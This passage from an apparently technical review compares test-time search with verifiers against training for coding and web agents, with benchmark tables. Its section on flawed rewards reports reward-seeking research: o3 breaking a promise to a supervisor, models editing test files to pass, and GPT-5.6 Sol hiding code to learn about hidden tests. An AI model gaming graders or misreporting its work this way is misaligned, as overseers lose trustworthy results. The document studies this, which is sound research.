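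Shen and colleagues attribute this to the new information that an agent can get only by acting. When told to check again, the agent changed its mind about 25% of the time. In one case, it noticed that it had looked at an address but had not changed it as instructed. When told to think longer at a step, it changed its action only 15% of the time, and most of those changes only reordered subtasks. Too many checks did harm because the agent sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Combining the methods gave no additional gain.

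The agent chose among its candidates by majority vote, so the experiment doesn't test search with a reward model, which can pick a good action even if it appears in only one of seven samples. The test is also small. With 62 tasks, five points is about three tasks, and the difference between more interaction and longer thoughts is one or two. The nine-point gain from adding a thought at all is more convincing, and it takes relatively little compute.

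Shen and colleagues then trained the same model to use more steps. They used repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with a prompted 27-billion-parameter model deciding which attempts had succeeded. It agreed with WebArena's official grade 88.9% of the time. The agent could take up to 10 steps in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 after that. These are the results on all 812 WebArena tasks and on WebVoyager, a set of 427 tasks on real websites:

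| Training | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 55.8% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 23.8% | 59.1% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 19.0% | 45.2% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 26.1% | 64.8% |

Allowing 30 steps from the start of training hardly helped on WebArena and hurt performance on WebVoyager, where the agent explored aimlessly. When the limit rose during training, the agent learned to take more steps and write less before each one. Training can therefore change both an agent's accuracy and how it uses tokens, which the break-even formula does not account for.

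Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, measured how quickly the benefit of generating extra candidate actions falls. Their agent used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and attempted the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks three times. The last column shows how many extra tokens each additional percentage point of accuracy required, compared with taking the first action proposed.

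| Method | Success rate | Tokens per task | Extra tokens per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 38.8% | 96,000 | – |
| 5 candidates, vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 101,000 |
| 10 candidates, vote | 43.2% | 920,000 | 187,000 |
| 20 candidates, vote | 43.0% | 1,800,000 | 406,000 |
| 5 candidates, arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 87,000 |
| 5 candidates, arbiter at contested steps | 47.9% | 405,000 | 34,000 |

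The arbiter is the same model, prompted to read the candidates and choose one. In the last row, the software follows a clear majority and calls the arbiter only when the margin is low, as in a three-to-two split, where it is 0.2. This worked better than calling the arbiter every time, partly because an arbiter can overrule a correct majority. The agent succeeded on 35.0% of the tasks in which the arbiter had overruled a strong majority, compared with 46.9% of the others.

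Lee and colleagues' 47.9% is slightly optimistic because it is the best result from several thresholds. The average across thresholds was 45.6%, still higher than any voting result. On longer tasks on real websites, voting did worse with more candidates, falling from 22.6% with one to 15.1% with 20. The version with an arbiter at contested steps reached 32.0%, but used more than five times as many tokens as a single candidate.

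Wei and colleagues' best trained agent scored 44.8% without sampling extra candidates. That was higher than every voting result and within about three points of the best result with an arbiter. The two setups differ, but the comparison suggests that training can replace a lot of sampling on familiar websites.

In Singhi and colleagues' experiment with household agents, reasoning added seven points, and a verifier with 16 candidates per step added another six. As a rough comparison, at the token counts and prices of the worked example, the thoughts would cost 5 cents per task, while the other 15 candidates, each with its own thought, would cost almost 90 cents. The 80 verdicts the verifier would have to write at every step would add to that. Fewer candidates might have achieved most of the gain, but reasoning would still be much better value.

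### Making search cheaper

One way to save money is to reuse parts of earlier attempts. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SWE-Replay*, did this for coding agents that make ten attempts at each problem. The first attempt starts from scratch. After that, the software flips a coin to decide whether to start again or to branch off from the middle of an earlier attempt. It chooses the branching point like this:

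1. Discard attempts whose final code breaks existing tests.
2. Group the remaining steps by which files the agent had opened before them, and favour groups that few steps belong to. A group with one step is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as a group with ten.
3. Within the group, favour steps where the agent wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, since these were probably hard decisions.

The software then restores the files as they were before that step and lets the agent choose again. A set of tests picks one of the ten results. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified and the cost per problem:

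| Model | Ten new attempts | With SWE-Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0%, $1.52 | 60.2%, $1.32 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 62.2%, $1.53 | 63.2%, $1.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4%, $2.88 | 75.6%, $2.38 |

The savings of 11% to 17% are modest but useful. The accuracy gains are small and could be due to chance. The abstract's "3.8%" is a relative increase, from 58.0% to 60.2%. Ding and Zhang give the agent the whole history up to the branching point, which costs little to reread from the cache. Graviet and Shah did not, and their branching did worse than starting again. Ding and Zhang's token counts also support the worked example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reading 35 times as many tokens as it wrote over ten attempts.

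Ding and Zhang also tried prompting a model to judge which step to branch from. The judging cost $1.87 per problem, more than the $1.44 for the coding agent itself. The agent solved 54% of 50 problems with the judge and 60% with the simple rules. The difference is only three problems, but the agent would have had to solve many more with the judge to justify the added cost.

Checking finished attempts can take as many tokens as generating them. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied the coding agent DeepSWE-Preview, which used about 850,000 tokens per problem to generate 16 attempts. Choosing among them took another 1,035,000. A trained verifier scored all 16 attempts, tests narrowed down the better-scoring half, and the verifier's scores decided among those that remained.

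LatentSift replaces that first round of reading with information the policy has already computed. A language model represents the text it reads and writes as long lists of numbers called hidden states. LatentSift compares the hidden states of each attempt with those of 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts from training. Attempts that resemble successes more than failures rank higher, with later steps counting more. A small trained scorer contributes half of the final ranking, and the verifier reads only the eight highest-ranked attempts.

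This reduced the tokens used for choosing by 62%, to 392,000, and the total including generation by about a third. The agent solved 60.1% of the problems, up from 59.3%. Using AgentPRM for the original full reading gave 59.8%, with 1,023,000 tokens.

A much simpler rule, keeping the eight attempts with the fewest steps, also did surprisingly well. It solved 58.4%, and for another coding agent, R2EGym, it solved 47.6%, compared with 47.7% for LatentSift. Developers can therefore get some of the saving without hidden states, which they can't access in closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

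A small verifier that only outputs a score is another option. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to judge solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model. Scoring 32 solutions to a mathematics problem added 2% to the computation needed to generate them. A large verifier that writes out its own reasoning added more than 150%. These are the results on the 2025 AIME:

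| Choice among 32 solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 51.9% |
| Highest verifier score | 60.8% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% |
| Vote combined with verifier scores | 69.1% |

The small verifier did worse than a plain vote when used alone to choose the answer, but combining it with the vote did better than the vote alone. One way to combine them is to add up the scores for each answer. If three solutions give the same answer and score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, that answer gets 1.2 and beats a different answer from a single solution that scored 0.9. This protects against one badly overrated solution. The large verifier did better, but only with more computation than it takes to generate 32 solutions.

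The 2% probably doesn't carry over to agents, because an agent's verifier also has to read the pages or files that the agent saw. Even so, scoring with a cheap model adds only about 5% to the cost of best-of-8 in the worked example. The vote is harder to apply to agents because two correct bug fixes may look quite different, while two mathematics solutions often end in the same number.

Checking adds the most accuracy for the compute it uses when finding an answer is much harder than confirming it. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied this on 100 BrowseComp questions in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*. One question describes a 1992 video game through obscure clues. Finding the game means searching through a huge number of candidates, but a few searches can confirm whether a proposed game fits the clues. The open model GLM-4.5 averaged 75 tool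 calls to find an answer and 18 to check one.

With eight attempts and a majority vote, GLM-4.5 answered 35.7% of the questions correctly. Increasing the attempts to 32 raised this to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls per question. Having the same model check the original eight answers instead raised it to 45% and took about 100 more calls. At OpenAI's price of one cent per web search, the checking would add roughly $1.00 per question and the extra attempts $5.60, excluding the cost of tokens.

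The verifier here is a prompted agent that does its own searches, so the result is weak evidence about trained reward models. The advantage also depends on the task. On GAIA, GLM-4.5 needed 17 calls to find an answer and 11 to check it, while K2 needed 6.2 and 5.8. When checking an answer takes almost as many calls as finding one, the money may be better spent on another attempt.

### What reasoning costs in practice

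The worked example assumes that an agent takes ten steps with or without thoughts, but in practice the number often changes. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that it made 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning off made the task 4.6 times as expensive because the agent read much more. In the example, a step without a thought costs 0.65 cents, so the thoughts recover their cost if the agent would otherwise need 18 steps instead of ten. But Wei and colleagues' prompted agents took more turns when they were told to think, so a developer has to measure the effect for each model.

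Higher effort does cost more, as it did for o1. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort, with no gain in accuracy. Almost half of the increase came from reading input, because the number of model calls nearly doubled.

Sun and colleagues therefore suggest starting at the lowest effort and trying again at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%, compared with its highest setting. The cost rose for four of the eight models. These results rely on a check that is always right, which makes the accuracy gain less impressive than it looks, because the method then succeeds whenever either attempt would and can't do worse than the highest setting alone. With an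 ordinary verifier, the agent would sometimes stop at a wrong answer and sometimes make an unnecessary second attempt, which would add to the cost.

It is hard to predict how much a reasoning model will write. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on mathematics, science and planning problems. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were within three points of each other in accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Token use could also vary widely when the same model answered the same question several times, even if it was right every time. These models are old and were not acting as agents, but there is no obvious reason why the total length of ten rounds of reasoning should be easier to predict than the length of one.

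Sampling several attempts costs more than making one, but the total varies less relative to its average. If the cost of one attempt typically varies by 50% around its average, the total for eight independent attempts varies by only about 18%, because the relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. Waiting time doesn't even out in the same way, because best-of-8 has to wait for its slowest attempt.

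## Which holds up better when tasks or conditions change?

Agents trained to imitate examples of specific tasks tend to fail when the task, the wording of its commands or the website changes. A reward model trained on the same tasks usually still helps after such changes. This favours search, but less than the published comparisons suggest, because an agent trained on varied enough examples can hold up just as well. The comparisons also leave out agents trained by reinforcement learning, which a flawed reward can harm more lastingly than it harms a search.

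### New tasks

Xia and colleagues built their reward model, AgentRM, after a small experiment. They first trained a policy on one task at a time and tested each version on that task and others, with a reward model picking one of five attempts. Each policy improved only on the task it had trained on. They then kept the policy fixed and trained a reward model on one task at a time. Most of these reward models also improved results on tasks they had not trained on.

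One proposed explanation for why reward models hold up better is that a policy has to produce each action word by word, so training ties it to the exact sequences in its examples. A reward model learns only a score for how well an attempt is going, which depends less on the exact wording.

The full reward model was trained on attempts at WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows its results on six other tasks with three policies that Xia and colleagues had not fine-tuned. Each cell gives the score of a single attempt, then the score with best-of-5.

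| New task | Test cases | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 112 | 52.1 → 70.6 | 62.6 → 72.0 | 49.0 → 67.9 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 20 | 22.5 → 30.0 | 31.7 → 43.0 | 29.3 → 35.9 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 60 | 37.7 → 33.3 | 64.1 → 67.9 | 56.6 → 66.1 |
| Maze | 25 | 52.0 → 80.0 | 76.0 → 96.0 | 60.0 → 72.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking things up) | 60 | 76.1 → 82.1 | 81.9 → 84.6 | 80.0 → 48.3 |
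| ToolOperation (to-do lists, spreadsheets) | 40 | 41.6 → 43.9 | 44.9 → 45.9 | 25.1 → 25.3 |

Across all nine tasks, the 70B policy gained 12.6 points from a reward model trained only on a much smaller model's attempts. Most of that gain came from the three tasks the reward model had trained on. Weighted by the number of test cases, the gain was about 16 points on those three tasks and about 7 on the six new ones. The 8B policy gained slightly more on the new tasks than on the original three, about 10 points compared with 8.

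On ToolQuery, Qwen's score fell by 31.7 points with the same reward model that had helped both Llama policies on the same tasks. Unless random sampling alone ruined Qwen's attempts, the reward model must have rated worse attempts above better ones. Xia and colleagues don't explain the drop, but one possibility is that Qwen writes its tool calls differently from the Llama model whose attempts the reward model was trained on. A developer who changes the policy should therefore test the reward model again, even if the tasks stay the same.

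Xia and colleagues also tested the reward model directly on pairs of states where one was clearly further along than the other. It ranked 94.7% of the pairs correctly in Maze and 77.0% in BabyAI, but only 57.9% in ToolOperation, where guessing would get 50%. On ToolQuery and PDDL, a language model simply prompted to judge was more accurate than the reward model.

The benefit also seems limited to agent tasks. With best-of-5, the policy's score on school mathematics problems fell from 81.1% to 79.1%, and its score on harder ones rose only from 48.4% to 49.2%. I read these results as a limit on transfer, because a useful verifier should clearly raise mathematics scores when it has five solutions to choose from. Xia and colleagues instead take them as a sign that the reward model has general reasoning ability.

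### Reworded commands

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents had understood ALFWorld or just memorised its commands. They reworded the commands without changing their meaning and adjusted the game to match. In one case, "clean apple with sink" became "clean apple using sink". Xia and colleagues later ran the same test on AgentRM.

The table shows success rates for agents that all use Llama 3 8B. AgentGym and Agent-FLAN learned by imitation from data that included ALFWorld. AgentRefine also learned by imitation, but its data did not include ALFWorld. AgentRM uses the untuned policy with best-of-5 sampling.

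| Agent | Original | "with" → "using" | "go to" → "move to" | "take X from Y" → "from Y take X" | No space in "drawer 1" | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 3 8B | 22.4% | 23.1% | 24.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| AgentGym | 61.9% | 29.1% | 49.2% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 37.5% |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 21.6% | 51.4% | 27.6% | 52.2% | 38.2% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 50.4% |
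| AgentRM | 54.5% | 54.5% | 53.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 51.3% |

Changing one preposition in a command cut Agent-FLAN's successes by two thirds. This is simple overfitting, because an agent that has memorised "clean with" keeps typing that command after it no longer exists.

Both papers list a fifth change, under which AgentGym falls to 5.9% and Agent-FLAN to 1.5%. These much lower scores have nothing to do with wording. They come from retraining the two agents without any ALFWorld examples, so they measure how well imitation of other tasks transfers to this game. It transfers terribly, since the untuned model scores 22.4%. (This isn't quite a before-and-after comparison, because Fu and colleagues trained from Meta's base model, while the untuned agent had also been through Meta's own later training.)

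AgentRM's reward model was also trained on ALFWorld, yet its fifth score is identical to its first, so Xia and colleagues apparently didn't retrain it. Their published averages, 52.4% for AgentRM and 48.5% for AgentRefine, include the fifth scores. Over the four real rewordings alone, AgentRM's lead shrinks to less than one percentage point, or about one game in 134.

Most of AgentRM's steadiness does not come from search. The untuned policy on its own has the same standard deviation across the conditions, 2.7 points. It was never trained on the old commands, so it had not learned to rely on them.

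The reward model was trained on the old wording, yet it added 28 to 32 points to the untuned policy's score under every wording. The exact gain is uncertain because Fu and colleagues ran the untuned agent with their own prompts, but it varied little between wordings. A reward model can handle "using" because it only has to read the command, while a policy has to write it.

### Can imitation be made robust?

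AgentRefine held up equally well with a single attempt and no reward model. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o invent thousands of small game worlds, each based on a different kind of person, and play both the game master and the player. Every game had to include at least two mistakes that the player then corrected. The policy learned from the reasoning and actions in these games, but the training loss excluded the mistaken turns. When those turns were included, results fell sharply.

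They credit the corrections for the agent's robustness, but their own smaller test suggests that the corrections didn't help with reworded commands. An agent trained on 8,000 games averaged 48.5% across the original and reworded commands, and one trained on games without corrections averaged 48.8% and was just as steady. Halving the number of games to 4,000 lowered the average to 31.0% and almost doubled the spread, so the number and variety of the games probably mattered more. The corrections did help on unfamiliar games. In SciWorld, the agent completed 33.1% of the average task with them and 21.3% without.

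AgentRefine and AgentRM can be compared directly on three games that were new to both, and AgentRM's search did better on only one. It scored much higher in BabyAI (70.6 against 50.4) but slightly lower in Jericho (30.0 against 32.3) and PDDL (33.3 against 37.8), even though it had five attempts to choose from.

Varied imitation has its own limits. The table gives success rates on four games other than ALFWorld, weighted by the number of test cases.

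| Agent | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct | 22.7% | 46.1% |
| Agent-FLAN | 12.0% | 19.8% |
| AgentRefine | 23.7% | 32.6% |

AgentRefine performs about as well as the model Meta released at 8 billion parameters, but well below it at 70 billion. Training a strong general model on agent examples may therefore make it worse at new tasks, so leaving such a model unchanged and adding a reward model looks safer.

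### Redesigned websites

Websites change in design as well as wording. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled on different eras of the web. The early designs have features such as a search box at the bottom of the page, and the fifth has pop-up advertisements. The tasks and the data behind the sites stay the same, so any change in an agent's score comes from the design.

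The agents imitated a stronger model on 128 goals, including its reasoning, plans and notes, and then attempted 103 others. These are the success rates of Qwen-3 4B:

| Designs used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
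| 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training the agent on only the oldest design raised its score by one point on that design but lowered it by nine on the modern one. Training on five designs improved results on all six, including the one the agent had never seen. Some of that gain may come from having five times as many trajectories, since Ishmam and Marino found that results kept improving as they added more. When they trained the agent on one design after another, it got worse at the first.

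Training that holds up poorly when conditions change can still be better than no training. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 1% of the tasks on any design. After training on the oldest design, it solved 18.1% of the tasks on that design and 7.1% on the fifth design, where it did worst.

Without any further training, the reasoning version of the Qwen model, which its developer had already trained to think at length, averaged 28.8% on these sites, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary version. It scored between 24.9% and 31.7% on every design. General training in reasoning can therefore carry over to unfamiliar websites. However, among larger Qwen models that can also read images, the reasoning version scored only 12.8%, against 23.0% for the ordinary version. Imitation could also undo the benefit, as the smaller reasoning model's score on the first design fell from 29.1% to 14.6%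 after training on that same design.

TIMEWARP doesn't test search with a reward model. A reward model has to read the redesigned pages too, so it might also lose accuracy.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better?

There are good reasons to expect reinforcement learning to hold up when tasks or conditions change. It trains on the agent's own attempts, which include its mistakes and sometimes its recoveries from them. Fu and colleagues had to make up examples of this kind, and these helped on unfamiliar games. Wei and colleagues trained their web agents with an update that also penalises drift from a reference version of the policy, which should protect some of its general ability.

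The direct evidence is much weaker than the argument. Wei and colleagues trained and tested on the same five websites. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that training raised small agents' share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions from 9.2% to at most 35.2%. But held-out questions can closely resemble the training questions, so a gain on them may not carry over to a different kind of task. Training was also unstable, and in one run the score collapsed for about 60 steps. Xia and colleagues leave training the policy with reinforcement learning to future work.

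The collapse of AgentGym and Agent-FLAN is therefore evidence against narrow imitation, but not against training in general.

### When the reward is wrong

Suppose a reward model for the banana-chip purchase overrates any product with "banana" in its name. A search will buy the strawberry banana crisps whenever one of its candidates does. Once the developer replaces the reward model, the next purchase is free of the error, because the policy never changed. (Replacing it can't cancel the orders already placed.)

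If the developer had used the same reward model to train the policy, the policy would have learned to click the first banana product it sees. Removing the reward model afterwards would not undo this, so the developer would have to retrain the policy or go back to an earlier copy.

Search has its own weakness when tasks change. A developer can test a trained policy before release, but search relies on its reward model's scores every time it runs, including on tasks where nobody has checked whether those scores are accurate.

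The agent's own account of its work is an obvious source of errors in that judgement. An agent that writes "I have checked that all requirements are met" may get a better score whether or not it checked anything. Even the verifier that Sun, Chen and colleagues built to run its own checks was twice misled by data the agent had produced.

A developer could withhold the agent's thoughts from the reward model, which would leave the agent less room to persuade it. When Xia and colleagues removed the thoughts from the reward model's input, the average score over nine tasks fell only from 61.5 to 61.1, so the reward model can apparently judge from the actions and pages alone. Removing the pages as well lowered the average to 58.3, and the Maze score fell from 80 to 44. These results don't show how easily persuasive thoughts would have fooled the original reward model, because none of the agents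 was trying to fool it.

### What a flawed reward can leave in the policy

Reinforcement learning may teach a policy a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts just like a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

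The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second set reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same coding task. The model first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

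They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but not when it believed only the leadership wanted honesty.

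Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while its choices among the other three changed little. The trend was clear on short programming tasks and the promise test, but the evidence was mixed on a set of more realistic agent exercises.

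They also tested two models trained with flawed rewards. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained both on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the test files, and both had learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the grader's supposed taste in coding style changed what the models wrote. The shift rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned a general tendency to please the grader. The training used fixed sets of tests as graders, so avoiding learned reward models, as DeepSeek did, isn't enough to prevent the problem.

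*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of another model, the open Olmo 3, from before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the effect. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result may only mean that the fake documents didn't work. But their own evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. I would treat reward-seeking as a real risk of reinforcement learning whose size probably varies a lot between models.

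Some current models exploit their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Adding search without training the policy further avoids creating new behaviour of this kind, but it doesn't remove what the policy already learned in its developer's training.

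Varied training made imitating agents steadier, but *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

The idea fits an argument by Højmark and colleagues that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every environment, while a trick that works in one environment is useless in most others. In the essay's model, even an initially very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if training is diverse enough.

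This result comes from equations and has not yet been shown in trained agents. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test such claims by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

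## What happens when the two are combined?

Agents that learned to reason in training usually improve further when a verifier chooses among their attempts. On software tasks, the gain ranges from about 1 to 17 percentage points and tends to be smaller for agents that already solve most tasks alone. A reward model can also supply rewards during training, and the agent may then keep much of the benefit without searching at test time.

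### Choosing among a coding agent's attempts

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because researchers have tested several generations of them on SWE-bench Verified. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 2,438 practice tasks, each with runnable tests, from 11 Python projects. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised its success rate from 7.0% to 20.6%.

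They then trained a second copy of the model as an outcome reward model. It reads a whole attempt, including the final code change, and predicts the word "yes" if the attempt solved the task or "no" if it didn't. The score is:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Choosing the attempt with the highest verifier score raised the success rate to 29.8% with 8 attempts and 32.0% with 16. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 42.8% of tasks, so this selection method achieved about half of the possible gain.

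The verifier's training data included 875 of the trained agent's own successes and an equal number of its failures. Pan and colleagues also tried to improve the agent by adding 868 of its successes to the 491 examples it imitated, but its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. One likely reason the agent's attempts helped train the verifier but made the agent worse is that a verifier also learns from failures, which this kind of imitation discards.

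In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger agent that solved 34.4% of the tasks in one attempt. Without written thoughts in its training examples, it solved 30.4%, so learning to reason added four percentage points. They then compared three kinds of verifier on up to 26 attempts per task.

An execution-based verifier runs tests. In R2E-Gym, a separately trained agent reads the bug report and writes new tests for it. The verifier keeps the code changes that do best on the project's existing tests, then counts how many of the new tests each one passes. An execution-free verifier only reads the attempt, as Pan and colleagues' yes-or-no model does. A hybrid verifier uses both methods.

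| Verifier | Success rate | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 34.4% | – |
| Execution-free | 42.8% | 28% |
| Execution-based | 43.7% | 31% |
| Hybrid | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect selector | 64.4% | 100% |

The tests often couldn't separate good fixes from bad ones. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect code changes. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others failed even on the official fix. A few passed a wrong fix and failed a correct one.

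The execution-free verifier relied too much on the agent's own account. In one failed attempt, it attended most to passages in which the agent said the fix worked, and it predicted success. But when the verifier could read only the final code change, the success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, so the rest of the attempt seems to help the verifier more than it misleads it.

The hybrid verifier keeps the few attempts with the highest reading scores and adds each one's reading score to the number of new tests it passed. Because the reading score is between 0 and 1, it only breaks ties among the attempts that remain. Here is an invented example in which the verifier keeps three attempts out of four:

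| Attempt | Reading score | New tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 8 | 8.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 9 | Dropped |

The verifier chooses B. Tests alone would have chosen D, and reading alone would have chosen A.

More testing was also a better use of computation than more attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the hybrid result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%. Jain and colleagues note that writing tests usually takes much less computation than making another attempt.

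### A verifier that has seen the answer

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking result since then. Its 32-billion-parameter agent, trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. It solved 68.2% when the paper's own reward model chose among eight attempts, but only 59.6% and 59.4% when the older verifiers from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym chose among the same attempts.

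The new reward model predicts, without running the tests, whether a code change would pass them. It first writes out its reasoning, then predicts what the test report would look like, and then makes the pass prediction. The software runs the model three times on each attempt and averages the answers.

However, this verifier's input includes the official fix and the hidden tests that grade the task. The older verifiers get neither, so the comparison is unfair. Nobody could use this verifier on a new bug, because a developer who had the official fix would not need the agent. Search therefore cannot reach 68.2% in practice. The results of about 59.5% are a better guide, and they suggest that selection adds between four and five points to this agent's score.

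Even with the answer available, the same reward model correctly predicted the test results of only 75.4% of individual attempts. A version with 72 billion parameters reached 77.0%.

### Selection as the bottleneck

*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested four public verifiers under fairer conditions. Its agents, called SWE-Hero, first learned to imitate 300,000 attempts by a larger model that could read and edit code but not run it. They then learned from 13,000 attempts that included running code. The verifiers chose among 32 of the agents' attempts at each task.

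| Verifier | 7B agent | 14B agent | 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, average attempt | 50.0% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| SWE-Gym | 52.9% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| R2E-Gym | 55.9% | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| SWE-Lego, 8B | 57.9% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SWE-Lego, 30B | 57.9% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Perfect selector | 76.0% | 78.4% | 79.8% |

The best verifier for each agent achieved between 23% and 30% of the gain possible with a perfect selector. Ludwig and colleagues call selection a critical bottleneck because the gap to a perfect selector kept growing as they added attempts. For the 32B agent, an average run solved 301 tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on about 99 more, but the best verifier gained only 22 or 23 of these.

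Even those gains may be slightly overstated, because they are for the best of four verifiers, chosen after the results were known. Also, the 32B agent's headline score, averaged over three other runs, is 62.2% rather than 60.1%. Compared with that score, choosing among 32 attempts added only 2.4 points.

Using a larger model was much more efficient here. The 14B agent solved 57.4% of the tasks with one attempt, almost as many as the 7B agent solved with 32 attempts and its best verifier. For these coding agents, a verifier therefore helped roughly as much as doubling the model's size, whereas Cobbe and colleagues found that it helped as much as a 30-fold increase in size in school mathematics.

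These agents learned only by imitation, and Ludwig and colleagues did not test models that reason at length. One agent trained by reinforcement learning, DeepSWE-Preview, did gain a lot from selection. Sun and colleagues list its success rate as 42.2% with one attempt and 59.0% with selection among 16 attempts.

### Searching through a reasoning model's text

Search can also work within the reasoning or choose among several long pieces of reasoning. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested this on six reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, using problems from three AIME exams and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. None of the tests involved an agent.

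Beam search never improved accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the search kept more than two unfinished answers. The non-reasoning models declined less sharply, and the other reasoning models stayed level or declined. But this beam search used no reward model. It kept the text to which the model itself assigned the highest probability, and probable text isn't necessarily correct. The result is therefore evidence against searching by the model's own probabilities, but it is little evidence about searching with a good process reward model.

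A simpler method samples several answers, keeps the shortest few and takes a majority vote among them. It needs no verifier and can even save time, because the software can stop as soon as the first few answers are complete. Whether it makes sense depends on whether a model's short answers are more accurate than its long ones. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two on problems for which each model had produced both:

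| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| R1-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
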